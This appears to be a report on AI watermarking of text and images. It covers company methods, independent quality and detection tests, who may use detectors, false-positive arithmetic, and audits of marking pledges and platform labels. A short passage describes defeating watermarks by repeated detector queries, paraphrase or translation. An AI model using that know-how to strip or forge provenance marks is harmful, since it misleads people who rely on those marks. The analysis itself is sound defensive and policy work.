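It is also uncertain how well a watermark aimed at the EU will work in languages other than English. Li said that settings tuned on English text would need recalibrating for Chinese. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven quality and detection, and wrote in September that no company had published such results for its own product. Most people in the EU do not write to a chatbot in English, so an English detection rate may be a poor guide to how well the watermark works for them.

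### Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI

Meta and Mistral have both published text watermarks. Meta's TextSeal starts from Aaronson's formula and switches at random between two secret keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. Its detector gives more weight to places where several next words were plausible, and can search a long document for the parts that AI wrote. Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. An AI company could use this to catch a competitor that had trained a model on its output, so it has a commercial reason to watermark text regardless of the law.

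Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* appeared on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's transition period ended. Keyrings holds several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, and TextOrca is the detector. Mistral reports detecting 91 to 95 per cent of marked 256-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in OpenAI's tests. Mistral has also published computer-checked proofs of the method's statistical guarantees.

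Each company's tests favour its own watermark. Sander and colleagues found that Meta's TextSeal beat SynthID-Text. OpenAI found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text. Mistral then found that Keyrings beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal's successor, which *TextSeal2* (2026) describes. The companies used different texts and models and made different compromises between detection and variety, so these results can all be true, but they do not give customers or regulators a reliable ranking.

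Publishing a text watermarking method does not show that a product uses it, as with Meta's image watermarks. Meta, Mistral and Microsoft have promised to watermark longer passages of text by signing the EU Code. xAI has not signed, but EU law still requires it to mark AI-generated text.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic's text watermark caused a great deal of public argument within days, whereas Google's had caused little. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions with thousands of participants and business press reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Somebody posted a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub and claimed it could remove the watermark. The tool received more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

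Some of the reaction came from misunderstanding the watermark. Blopig reports academics asking whether it consisted of invisible characters, whether a simple search-and-replace would remove it, and whether it meant that Turnitin, the software many universities use to check essays, would finally work. The first question had some basis, because people had found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, which OpenAI described as a by-product of training. But Claude's watermark consists only of the choice of words, so there are no hidden characters to remove. Companies that sell AI-text classifiers can't check for the watermark because they don't have Anthropic's key.

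The most common complaint was that watermarking would damage code. The law firm ArentFox Schiff raised a related objection about prose in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. The firm argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a system that nudges a model towards "overcast" instead of "grey" chooses a word because of a secret key and not because it fits best.

This is true, but an unmarked model also chooses between "overcast" and "grey" by a random number. If the choice matters to the meaning, the model should give the better word a much higher probability, and a distortion-free watermark preserves that probability. The objection is stronger against an older approach, which raises the probability of words on a favoured list and so changes what the model tends to write. Nemecek and colleagues think much of the alarm about code came from applying results for that older approach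 to a product that reportedly uses a different one.

### An outside test of SynthID-Text

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, at Case Western Reserve University in the US, could not test Claude because they could not turn off its watermark for comparison. Instead, they ran the public version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

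For prose, the team gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated three answers to each. The first had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same random seed, the number that starts off the software's random choices. The third had no watermark and used a different seed. Two unwatermarked answers to the same question also differ, so the third answer showed how much difference to expect without a watermark. For code, the team did the same with 364 programming problems and ten attempts at each. They decided in advance how small a difference would count as no real difference.

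| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity (how surprising another model finds the prose) | −0.3% | −0.3% | 5% either way |
| How often an AI judge preferred the watermarked prose | 50.1% | 51.5% | 45% to 55% |
| Working programs, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% | Within 5 points of the unmarked rate |
| Working programs, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% | |
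| Watermarks detected in prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% | |
| Watermarks detected in prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% | |

For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On Llama, changing the seed moved the perplexity score by 1.5 per cent, more than the watermark did.

The watermark may harm code more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a loss of three percentage points on Llama and no measurable loss on Gemma. On Llama, watermarked programs worked 3.1 points less often, but the margin of error, which excluded zero, extended slightly beyond the five-point limit, so the true loss could be larger. One possible explanation is that a distortion-free watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged on average across all keys, whereas any test or product uses particular keys, which may happen to favour worse choices in common pieces of code. A programmer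 might reasonably care about a loss of that size, but it is far from the general damage that many users predicted, and it appeared on only one of two small models.

Detection in code was only slightly better than guessing. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of marked from unmarked text, code scored 0.55 on Gemma and 0.57 on Llama, against 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than one in a hundred reached 200 tokens. A watermark that barely changes the code cannot do it much harm for users, but it makes it harder for a company to show that it can detect its own output. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty.

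The detection rates for prose are far below OpenAI's 80 and 95 per cent, at the same false-positive rate and the same lengths. The comparison is unfair to SynthID-Text in some ways, because Nemecek and colleagues used small models and a simple detector that averages the scores, while Google's public software also includes a trained one. The texts also differed. But Nemecek and colleagues have no watermark to sell, and their test shows how much a detection rate can depend on the set-up.

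### Which claims outsiders can check

Evidence about SynthID-Text on a downloaded model cannot show what happens inside Claude or Gemini, whose developers choose the settings. Nemecek and colleagues sorted the claims on both sides by what it would take to test them.

| Subject | Users' objection | Companies' assurance | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The watermark makes the output worse | It has no practical effect | On open-weight models, yes; on the product, only with matched outputs, marked and unmarked |
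| Hidden characters and cost | The watermark adds invisible characters | It adds no characters and no extra tokens | Yes, on the product itself |
| Surveillance | It secretly identifies the user | It carries no identifying information | No; someone would have to audit the company's keys |
| Removal | It is too easy to remove, or impossible to remove | It survives light editing but not a full rewrite | On open-weight models, yes; on the product, only with access to its detector |
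| People's own writing | It will mark human work that AI has edited | It shows that the model was involved, not who the author was | Only with access to a detector that gives scores |

Users can directly test only one of the assurances on Claude, the one about hidden characters and extra tokens, and their inspections have so far supported it. Light editing leaves much of the signal in a long passage, while translation or a thorough paraphrase generally destroys it, so the two objections about removal, which contradict each other, are both wrong as stated. OpenAI's figures suggest that editing must be very light to leave the watermark reliably detectable, since replacing a tenth of the words hid about a quarter of the watermarks that its detector had been finding.

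The dispute over surveillance is the hardest to settle. The published SynthID-Text method puts no information about the user into the text, but a company could still identify the source of a text by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matched. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key can reveal a user, organisation or chat. Outsiders cannot confirm this by studying Claude's text, because it would look the same whether or not each customer had a different key. Finding that a company held many keys would not prove that it was tracking people either, since Mistral's method uses many keys simply to keep the model's answers varied. An auditor would have to see how the company assigned its keys.

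The quality dispute has become easier to settle since Nemecek and colleagues wrote about it. OpenAI's API customers can now turn textGrain on or off, so a researcher with an ordinary account can compare marked and unmarked answers from the same model. OpenAI has published its own comparison, which according to 樊 found no meaningful loss of performance in its Astra model on several benchmarks, and outsiders can try to reproduce it. Anthropic could make the same kind of test possible by adding a single setting.

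It would also help to know when each company switches its watermark off. Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" where only one word will do, as after "2 + 2 =". That could mean that the software stops watermarking whenever the model is nearly certain of the next word, or that the tournament has no effect there. A company that stopped watermarking too readily could leave much of its model's factual writing unmarked and still truthfully say that the model has a watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found no company that had published such a cut-off or the share of text that falls below it, and they argue that doing so would reveal nothing about the key.

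## Who can check for a mark, and what the result proves

At the White House in July 2023, the companies promised both to mark AI-generated content and to provide tools for checking it. Anyone can now try several of these tools on images, but the public usually can't check text, because OpenAI and Anthropic open their text detectors only to organisations they have approved.

### The detectors

The table shows who could use which detector in early December 2026. It relies on the companies' own help pages and, for Google's tool, on ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026), an article in the Swiss trade press.

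| Detector | What it reads | Who may use it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's marks in images, audio and PDFs | Anyone | Whether it found a mark from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Content Provenance API | The same marks | Developers, free within usage limits | A separate answer for each kind of mark |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, audio and video from Google and its partners | Anyone | Whether it found a watermark |
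| Claude Content Checker | Content Credentials that Claude attached to files | Anyone, free | Whether the file has one |
| OpenAI's text detector | textGrain | Approved research and academic institutions, free | Whether it found a watermark |
| Anthropic's text detector, in private preview | Claude's text watermark | Approved organisations of several kinds | Whether the text carries Claude's mark |

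OpenAI's API gives no overall verdict. In a sample result from its developer guide, the software finds an image's Content Credential but not its watermark. The answer for a Content Credential is "detected" only if the record is intact, OpenAI issued it and it describes AI generation. An intact record from another company's image generator is therefore reported as "not_detected". The result can still name the other company, but a customer whose program reads only the main answer would miss that evidence.

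OpenAI offers higher usage limits for newsroom verification, fact-checking, research and regulatory oversight, but not for commercial fraud prevention. An insurer screening thousands of photographs of damaged cars would have to stay within the default limits.

Google gave an early version of its detector to a small group of media professionals in 2025, and Kohli announced the public version on 7 October 2026. ICTjournal reports that Google's other checks, in its search engine, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser, handle more than a million requests a day. Google counted 100 billion watermarked images and videos in May and 180 billion in October, an increase of more than 500 million a day. People therefore make roughly one check for every 500 items that Google marks. ICTjournal does not mention text among the things the public detector reads, so ordinary users apparently can't check a reply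 from Gemini.

The two companies with documented text detectors have chosen different groups of users. Anthropic accepts applications from regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection or how people understand the results, and says other applications are outside the programme. On these terms, a university could study OpenAI's detector but not use it to check its students' essays. A newspaper could apply to Anthropic but apparently not to OpenAI, although the EU Code intends restricted text detectors for experts including journalists. OpenAI says its terms are consistent with its obligations.

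### Open or restricted access

The argument for open access is that a mark is only informative to people who can check for it. The person who needs to know whether a picture is real is usually the one who has just received it. When OpenAI launched its verification page in May 2026, it argued that provenance should be easier for people to verify. Open access also lets outsiders measure how often a detector is wrong. If the company decides who can test the detector, critics need its permission to check its claims.

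The main argument for restricting access to detectors is that they make mistakes and people get wrongly accused. Rijo reports that OpenAI restricts its text detector because of the risk of errors.

A detector can also help people who want to defeat the mark. Someone trying to remove a watermark can change a few words, check the text and repeat until the detector finds nothing. A forger can keep the changes that bring a text closer to a positive result, until something the model never wrote passes as its work. Both methods need many checks, which is probably why OpenAI sets strict rate limits on its image and audio API "against misuse" and tells customers not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer or evade a watermark.

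For text, the risk of false accusations is a better reason to restrict access to detectors than the risk of helping people remove watermarks. Translation or a thorough paraphrase usually removes a text watermark without the help of a detector. Image watermarks are also vulnerable to attack, but the companies have opened their image detectors anyway, probably because those detectors make fewer errors. In Google DeepMind's own tests, its detector found 98 per cent of image watermarks after several severe edits, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

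Text detectors do much worse. In September, Nemecek and colleagues found no company that published detection rates by language for its own product, but OpenAI now does. It wrote 500 English prompts on varied topics and translated them into the other 23 official languages of the EU. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found 69.0 per cent of watermarks in Spanish, the best result, and 42.2 per cent in Romanian, the worst. The English rate was therefore at most 69.0 per cent, well below the 80 to 95 per cent that OpenAI reported for passages on psychology. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages below 60 per cent, which raised their rates.

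### What a 1 per cent error rate means in practice

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that finds 59 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked ones. The share of correct flags depends on how many students used the marked model. Nemecek and colleagues measured the 59 per cent detection rate on 400-token passages from a small Google model, and it is within OpenAI's range for European languages.

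| | 200 essays came from the model | 2,000 essays came from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked essays that the detector flags | 118 | 1,180 |
| Unmarked essays that it flags | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 94% |
| Marked essays that it misses | 82 | 820 |
| Share of unflagged essays that came from the model | 0.8% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds that an essay came from the model by 0.59/0.01, or 59:

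odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

If 200 of 10,000 essays are marked, the detector would flag 118 of them, along with 98 of the 9,800 unmarked essays. A lecturer who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse 98 students. Running their essays through the detector again would not clear them, because the words and the key would be the same.

Cutting false positives helps more here than finding more watermarks. If the detector found all 200 marked essays, 67 per cent of its flags would be right. If it still found only 118 but wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of the unmarked essays, 92 per cent would be right. But a company normally reduces false positives by demanding stronger evidence, which makes its detector miss more watermarks.

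### Whether the error rate is really 1 per cent

The calculation assumes the advertised false-positive rate is accurate. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text detectors and three image detectors in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* and found that the real rate can be much higher.

One cause is that the usual guarantee on false positives is an average over all possible secret keys, whereas a company picks one key and uses it on everything. If nine keys in ten never flagged human writing and the tenth flagged 10 per cent of it, the average would still be 1 per cent. A key may by chance favour word combinations that are common in ordinary prose, so that its pattern appears in the writing of people who have never used the model.

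OpenAI's detector is not public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the company's technical report. They tried 1,000 random keys on 12 collections of text, most of which had 10,000 passages. On the collection where the detector did worst, 4.5 per cent of keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5 per cent, and some keys exceeded 2 per cent on several collections. At 2 per cent, the university with 200 marked essays would wrongly flag 196 others, and only 38 per cent of its flags would be right. But most keys were fine, and OpenAI can test a key on human writing before using it.

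The second cause affects detectors that have no formula for their threshold, such as the trained detector for SynthID-Text. A company has to set the threshold by scoring texts that it knows are unmarked, and this works only if the texts checked later are similar. Dao and colleagues set thresholds using general web pages and then checked computer code. All 1,000 keys flagged more than 1.5 per cent of the unmarked code, and the average key flagged more than a third. Hardly any keys failed on about half of the text collections, but nearly all failed on the rest. The detector also became less reliable as more years separated the texts used to set the threshold from the texts it checked.

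Google and Anthropic have not published which detector they run, so the finding does not show that theirs would flag a third of human-written code. Either company could set a separate threshold for code or refuse to check it. But the finding weakens one of the main advantages of watermarks over AI-text classifiers, the promise of a known error rate. If a detector relies on sample texts, its error rate on unfamiliar kinds of writing is uncertain, much as a classifier's is.

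Where the threshold does come from a formula, Dao and colleagues recommend making it far stricter. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent, the company sets the average false-positive rate across keys at 0.0025 per cent. At most one key in 200 can then be bad, meaning that its rate is above 0.5 per cent, since more would push the average too high. The company therefore has at most a 0.5 per cent risk of drawing a bad key, and a good key has at most a 0.5 per cent risk of flagging an unwatermarked text. In the tests, this removed every bad key. The rebuilt textGrain detector still found 99.9 per cent of watermarks in 1,000-token passages, but detection rates generally fell more for shorter passages, which are probably most of what people want to check.

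The correction can't fix detectors that depend on sample texts, and Dao and colleagues advise against using these detectors at all where a false positive would do serious harm. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, an earlier guide from the US think tank Brookings, likewise predicted that watermarks would be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

### What each result supports

A correct positive result shows that the model was involved, but not that it was the author. Anthropic points out that people often use Claude to proofread, translate, summarise or convert material that came from elsewhere. A student who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude for an English version will hand in a watermarked text, even though the argument is the student's own. Whether that is cheating depends on the university's rules.

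Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, told 樊 that a watermark is a clue to a text's origin and cannot show how much of it a person wrote. OpenAI adds that a mark does not establish who owns the content, whether anyone had to disclose the use of AI, or who is legally responsible.

People can also produce a true positive on purpose. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could ask ChatGPT to make a trivial change to it and circulate the result. The detector would correctly find the marks, and readers would be misled only if they took this to mean that the photograph was invented.

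An intact Content Credential is stronger evidence than a watermark because a cryptographic signature does not match by accident. The calculation about essays therefore does not apply to it. The signer's description of the file may still be false.

The absence of a mark shows very little. In the essay example, it multiplies the odds that the marked model was involved by 0.41/0.99, or about 0.41, so a lecturer who had strong suspicions before the check should still have them afterwards. It also does not rule out another company's model. A student in London or New York who uses ChatGPT will normally get text without a watermark, because OpenAI adds one by default only in the EU. The essay may also have come from an older model, or from an app whose developer left the watermark off.

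A negative result can rule out somewhat more for pictures. If SynthID really does detect 98 per cent of marked pictures after severe edits, finding no watermark cuts the odds that the picture came from a Google or OpenAI product that marks its output by a factor of about 50. The picture could still have come from an open-weight model. OpenAI tells customers to treat "not_detected" as an absence of evidence, and to combine automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high.

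### Between open and closed

The most common compromise is to approve users one by one, and for images this has been a step toward open access. Google's detector went from selected media professionals to the public in about a year. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* invited a first group of testers, including research labs, to apply for access to its image classifier in 2024, and the company's public verification page followed two years later. Anthropic plans to expand access to its text detector over time, and OpenAI says its approach may change, but neither has given a date. Open access may take longer for text because text detectors would have to become much more reliable first.

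A company can also return a score instead of a verdict. Mistral's detector produces a p-value, the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high. An expert can use it to see whether a text barely crossed the threshold or far exceeded it. But a p-value of 1 per cent does not mean a 99 per cent chance that the model wrote the text. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All* quotes Anthropic as saying that someone who checks a text can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". To do that, they would also need to know how common Claude's text is among the texts they are checking, which is why the same flag implied a probability of 55 per cent in one column of the example and 94 per cent in the other. Scores also help attackers, who can see whether each change brought them closer to their goal. Companies could sensibly give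 scores to approved experts and simpler answers to everyone else.

The third possibility is a mark that anyone can check without the company's help. Signed metadata already works this way, because other people can verify a signature without being able to forge one. Most watermarks don't, because the detector needs the same secret key that embeds the mark. In principle a company could hide a digital signature in the watermark, but there is little room for one. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, while the version of SynthID for images that Google offers its partners carries 136.

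According to InfoQ (2026), Google has released open-source tools for text watermarking, and OpenAI plans to do the same with textGrain. Anyone can use such software to mark and check text with their own key, but they need OpenAI's key to check ChatGPT's text. The central point of Bray's blog post *Text Watermarking* (2026) is that the company has to keep only the starting number for its random choices secret, and can then decide who is entitled to a check.

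### Many companies, many keys

A lecturer who wanted to know whether any chatbot had written an essay would need a separate check from each provider. Google and Anthropic use versions of the same watermarking method, but a detector with only Google's key would not detect the watermark in Claude's text.

Using more detectors also increases the number of texts wrongly flagged. If four companies' detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, and their mistakes are independent, 3.9 per cent of unmarked texts will be flagged by at least one detector. At the university with 9,800 innocent essays, about 386 would be wrongly flagged instead of 98. With ten detectors the rate is 9.6 per cent. A shared service could hold the total near 1 per cent by limiting each of the ten detectors to a false-flag rate of 0.1 per cent, but it would then miss more watermarks from every company.

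The EU Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt some form of interoperable detection. Images, audio and video are closest to having it. Any software that supports C2PA can read a Content Credential from any company, and InfoQ reports that Meta uses C2PA metadata. Google's detector recognises SynthID watermarks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and ICTjournal expects it to add content from Apple. In May, OpenAI said it aimed to support checking across platforms "in the upcoming months", but its checking page still detects only OpenAI's marks. Someone with a picture of unknown origin is therefore better off starting with Google's detector.

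One option under the Code is a shared detector run by a consortium, which must be open to any other signatory. Google's platform is similar, but it is one company's service for chosen partners, so it may need new terms before it qualifies.

There is little public sign of a shared system for text with two months to go. OpenAI and Anthropic use different methods and different keys, and their help pages describe no way to check both at once. A common interface could send one query to both detectors, but each company would still decide whom to approve for access to its own. A fact-checker with access to Anthropic's detector but not OpenAI's could learn that Claude had probably not written a text, but could not check whether ChatGPT had.

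## Whether the companies have kept their promises

A company can keep a promise to mark AI-generated content in three senses. It may have announced a measure, such as a new watermark, which anyone can check by reading the company's web pages. Its products may apply the mark to what people generate with them, which a tester can check by generating content and inspecting the files. And the mark may reach the public, so that someone scrolling through Instagram learns that AI made a video. Checking this requires posting the files and looking at what other users see.

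The companies do best when judged by their own documents, on which the White House signatories score an average of 92 per cent for marking. Researchers who inspected images from 50 popular generators in 2025 found marks in images from 38 per cent of the generators. That autumn, journalists posted AI images and videos on five social platforms, which labelled 33 per cent of them. These figures cover different companies and count different things, so they can't be compared exactly, but OpenAI and Google appear in all three sets of evidence.

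### What the companies announced

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the pledge. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledge's wording, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

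A company earned a point on a question only if its own documents showed that it had taken the action described. News reports, leaks and outside tests did not count. The same rule applied to every company, but a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it did the work and published nothing about it. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting.

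The companies scored 53 per cent overall on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13 per cent. Average scores varied widely across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
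| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | 23% |

Four of the 30 questions were about marking: whether the company marks audio, whether it marks images, whether it has a tool for recognising its own content, and whether it works with others on a common technical framework. Fourteen companies scored 100 per cent, Stability AI scored 75 per cent and Apple scored zero.

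### What a score of 100 per cent required

Eight of the 14 companies with full marks received all four points by default because their flagship models did not generate images or sound. These were Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI.

Giving a company these points is defensible, since one that makes no pictures cannot break a promise to mark them, but the points also count towards its overall score, where they look like an achievement. Inflection earned 11 of the 30 available points, four of them for marking content it did not produce. Without those four questions, its overall score would fall from 37 to 27 per cent. Palantir similarly received full marks for protecting its model weights because, as far as the team knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without that default, the average for the commitment would be 17 per cent, the figure in the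 paper's abstract.

Wang and colleagues point out the problem and calculate a separate average for the eight companies that made images or sound. That average is 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The team did not apply the default consistently. Amazon got the point for sound because its flagship model, Nova, produced no sound. Stability AI's flagship, Stable Diffusion 3.5, produced none either, but the company lost the point, presumably because it also sells a music generator. The flagship models of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft wrote only text, yet the team scored these companies on their other products. The written criterion covers "any of their publicly available AI models", so the team should arguably have looked beyond the flagship for every company. Some of the eight companies with default points might then have lost a few of those points.

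The evidence was sometimes thin even for companies that had something to mark. Meta earned its point for audio by introducing AudioSeal, a method for watermarking speech, but did not show that any product used it. Adobe earned its audio point for an app that lets creators sign their own work, including recordings. OpenAI earned its points for audio and images by stating that it had put tamper-resistant watermarks on its audiovisual content, though it had not yet released a watermark for images. It probably deserved the image point anyway, because its signed metadata also counted under the pledge.

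The question about checking tools was equally easy to pass. Neither OpenAI nor Google had opened its detector to everyone, but the pledge did not require that, so Wang and colleagues had little reason to withhold the points. They also had no way to score "robust", because the word was undefined. The rubric does not measure how much of a company's output carries a mark or how often the mark survives.

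Apple's score of zero is also weak evidence. The company had said it intended to label AI images in their metadata, but the team found no proof that it had done so in the five months between signing and the cut-off.

The method comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Such indexes are good at exposing secrecy. On marking, though, companies earn points for describing their watermarks, so a company that marks every image without saying so earns none.

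Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledge as well as the companies. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, and suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing. Eight of the signatories had published some account of their compliance, and the team disagreed with parts of several. Meta, for example, counted public documents about its models as fulfilling the promise to share information with other companies and governments. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied.

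### What image generators put in their files

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, researchers at Maastricht University, directly tested 50 widely used image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Ten came from companies that run their own models, 30 were top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The journal *Policy & Internet* published the study in 2026 as *Missing the Mark*.

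The team generated at least two images with each system, using its standard settings. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other asked for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. The researchers then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two invisible watermarks for which they had detectors, Google's and an open-source one. They also read each provider's documentation and any available code. They counted a system as marking its images if they found a mark or if the provider said that it applied one, so this survey also relies partly on the providers' own statements.

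| Type of system | Number tested | Marked its images | Marked only some images | Always added a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| App using another company's named model | 15 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| App that does not disclose its model | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 14 | 5 | 4 |

The headline figure of 38 per cent counts 19 of the 50 systems, 14 that marked their images and five that marked only some of them. In their abstract, the researchers call this "adequate" watermarking, which is generous. Six of the 19 relied on ordinary metadata that anyone can delete or rewrite, and the researchers doubted that such metadata would meet the EU's robustness standard. Only one of the 50 systems, Google's Gemini, had both metadata and an invisible watermark, the combination that the EU Code now requires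 for images.

Visible labels were even rarer. Four systems always added one, and five others made it optional or added it only in the free version. Some small companies used the label to sell subscriptions, since paying customers could get pictures without it.

Five of the White House signatories had products in the survey's sample (OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Microsoft and Stability AI), and all five marked their images in those products. Most of the systems without marks came from companies that had never promised to add them, so the survey's headline figure of 38 per cent is a poor measure of how many promises were broken.

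It is less clear that the pledge led companies to add marks. Ideogram, Midjourney, Runway and xAI, which use their own models, also added them, though none had signed. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest a commercial motive. Many large AI companies also run a social network or a search engine, and marks help them keep AI images out of their feeds and training data.

Marking was weakest where one company's model was used through another company's service. Stability AI watermarked images in DreamStudio, its own app, but researchers found no mark on images from two of its open-weight models when they ran the models through Hugging Face. Images from many apps built on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs models also had no detectable mark, although both developers use watermarks themselves. It is unclear from the White House text whether this breaks Stability AI's promise.

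The researchers may have missed some marks. A company could have used a watermark it had not disclosed, and some systems had no download button, so saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. The researchers also did the work more than a year before the EU's marking duty began, and said they were not trying to judge compliance. They have published their inspection software, so anyone could repeat the test on the same 50 systems now that the EU's last deadline, 2 December 2026, has passed. The results would be the most direct evidence of what the law has changed.

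Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, found that Google had become more consistent in attaching Content Credentials over the previous five months. Meta did not seem to attach them to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of C2PA. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Meta did record that its images were made by AI, using a field in ordinary photo metadata. This satisfies the White House promise if unsigned metadata counts as "robust provenance". That is hard to accept, because a free program can erase the metadata.

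Companies also seem to have kept their promise to provide checking tools less well than the scores suggest. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them.

### What users of social platforms see

An AI label on a social network usually depends on two companies. The AI developer has to mark the file, and the platform has to read the mark and tell its users. Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Google had all made public promises about the second step.

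The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used one video to test whether platforms preserve AI labels and show them to viewers. In October 2025, its reporters made the video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that the file had a Content Credential saying that generative AI had created it. They then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice that viewers had to click on the description to find. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credential, so nobody who downloaded the video again could use it to check where the video came from.

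One video is a small sample, but the result was the same on nearly every platform, and the reporters had checked that the video carried the mark before they posted it. The platforms had made different promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, so in this test they broke a specific promise. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Snapchat had no apparent connection to the standard.

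Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a much larger test at about the same time. Over three weeks, its journalists published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators, even though each company controls both the generator and the platform.

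For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first. IPTC, whose vocabulary for describing AI content all three companies use, has published some details of which marks each platform could read.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | OpenAI's content | Google's content | Meta's content |
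|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | Not reported | Missed |
| TikTok | About a third | Not reported | Not reported | Missed |
| Instagram | 14% | Apparently unable to read it | Apparently unable to read it | Some |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied at 67 per cent because each recognised content from only two of the three companies. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not Meta's ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both, but its software could not interpret Google's Content Credentials, which used a different version of the C2PA standard from OpenAI's and contained more complex records. Instagram apparently read only the ordinary metadata, which would explain why it labelled just 15 of 105 images.

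These are compatibility failures, and most look easy to fix. IPTC recommends that developers write the information in both places, which would help, although IPTC maintains one of the two formats and wants people to use it. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, said that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms already read the records but sometimes use them only internally. If he is right, some platforms knew that pictures were AI-generated and did not tell their users.

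Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports a more favorable figure, that Facebook users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content during 29 days in October 2024. Meta does not say how much AI content was on Facebook in that period, so the count can't be converted into a success rate. Indicator's sample is much smaller, but the journalists knew that AI had made every item in it, so they could calculate the share that was labeled.

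David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the second audit confirmed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The results do not fully support that claim, because LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled everything from OpenAI months before any marking duty began in the EU or California. But the companies knew those laws were coming, so the improvement is not clearly a success for voluntary action.

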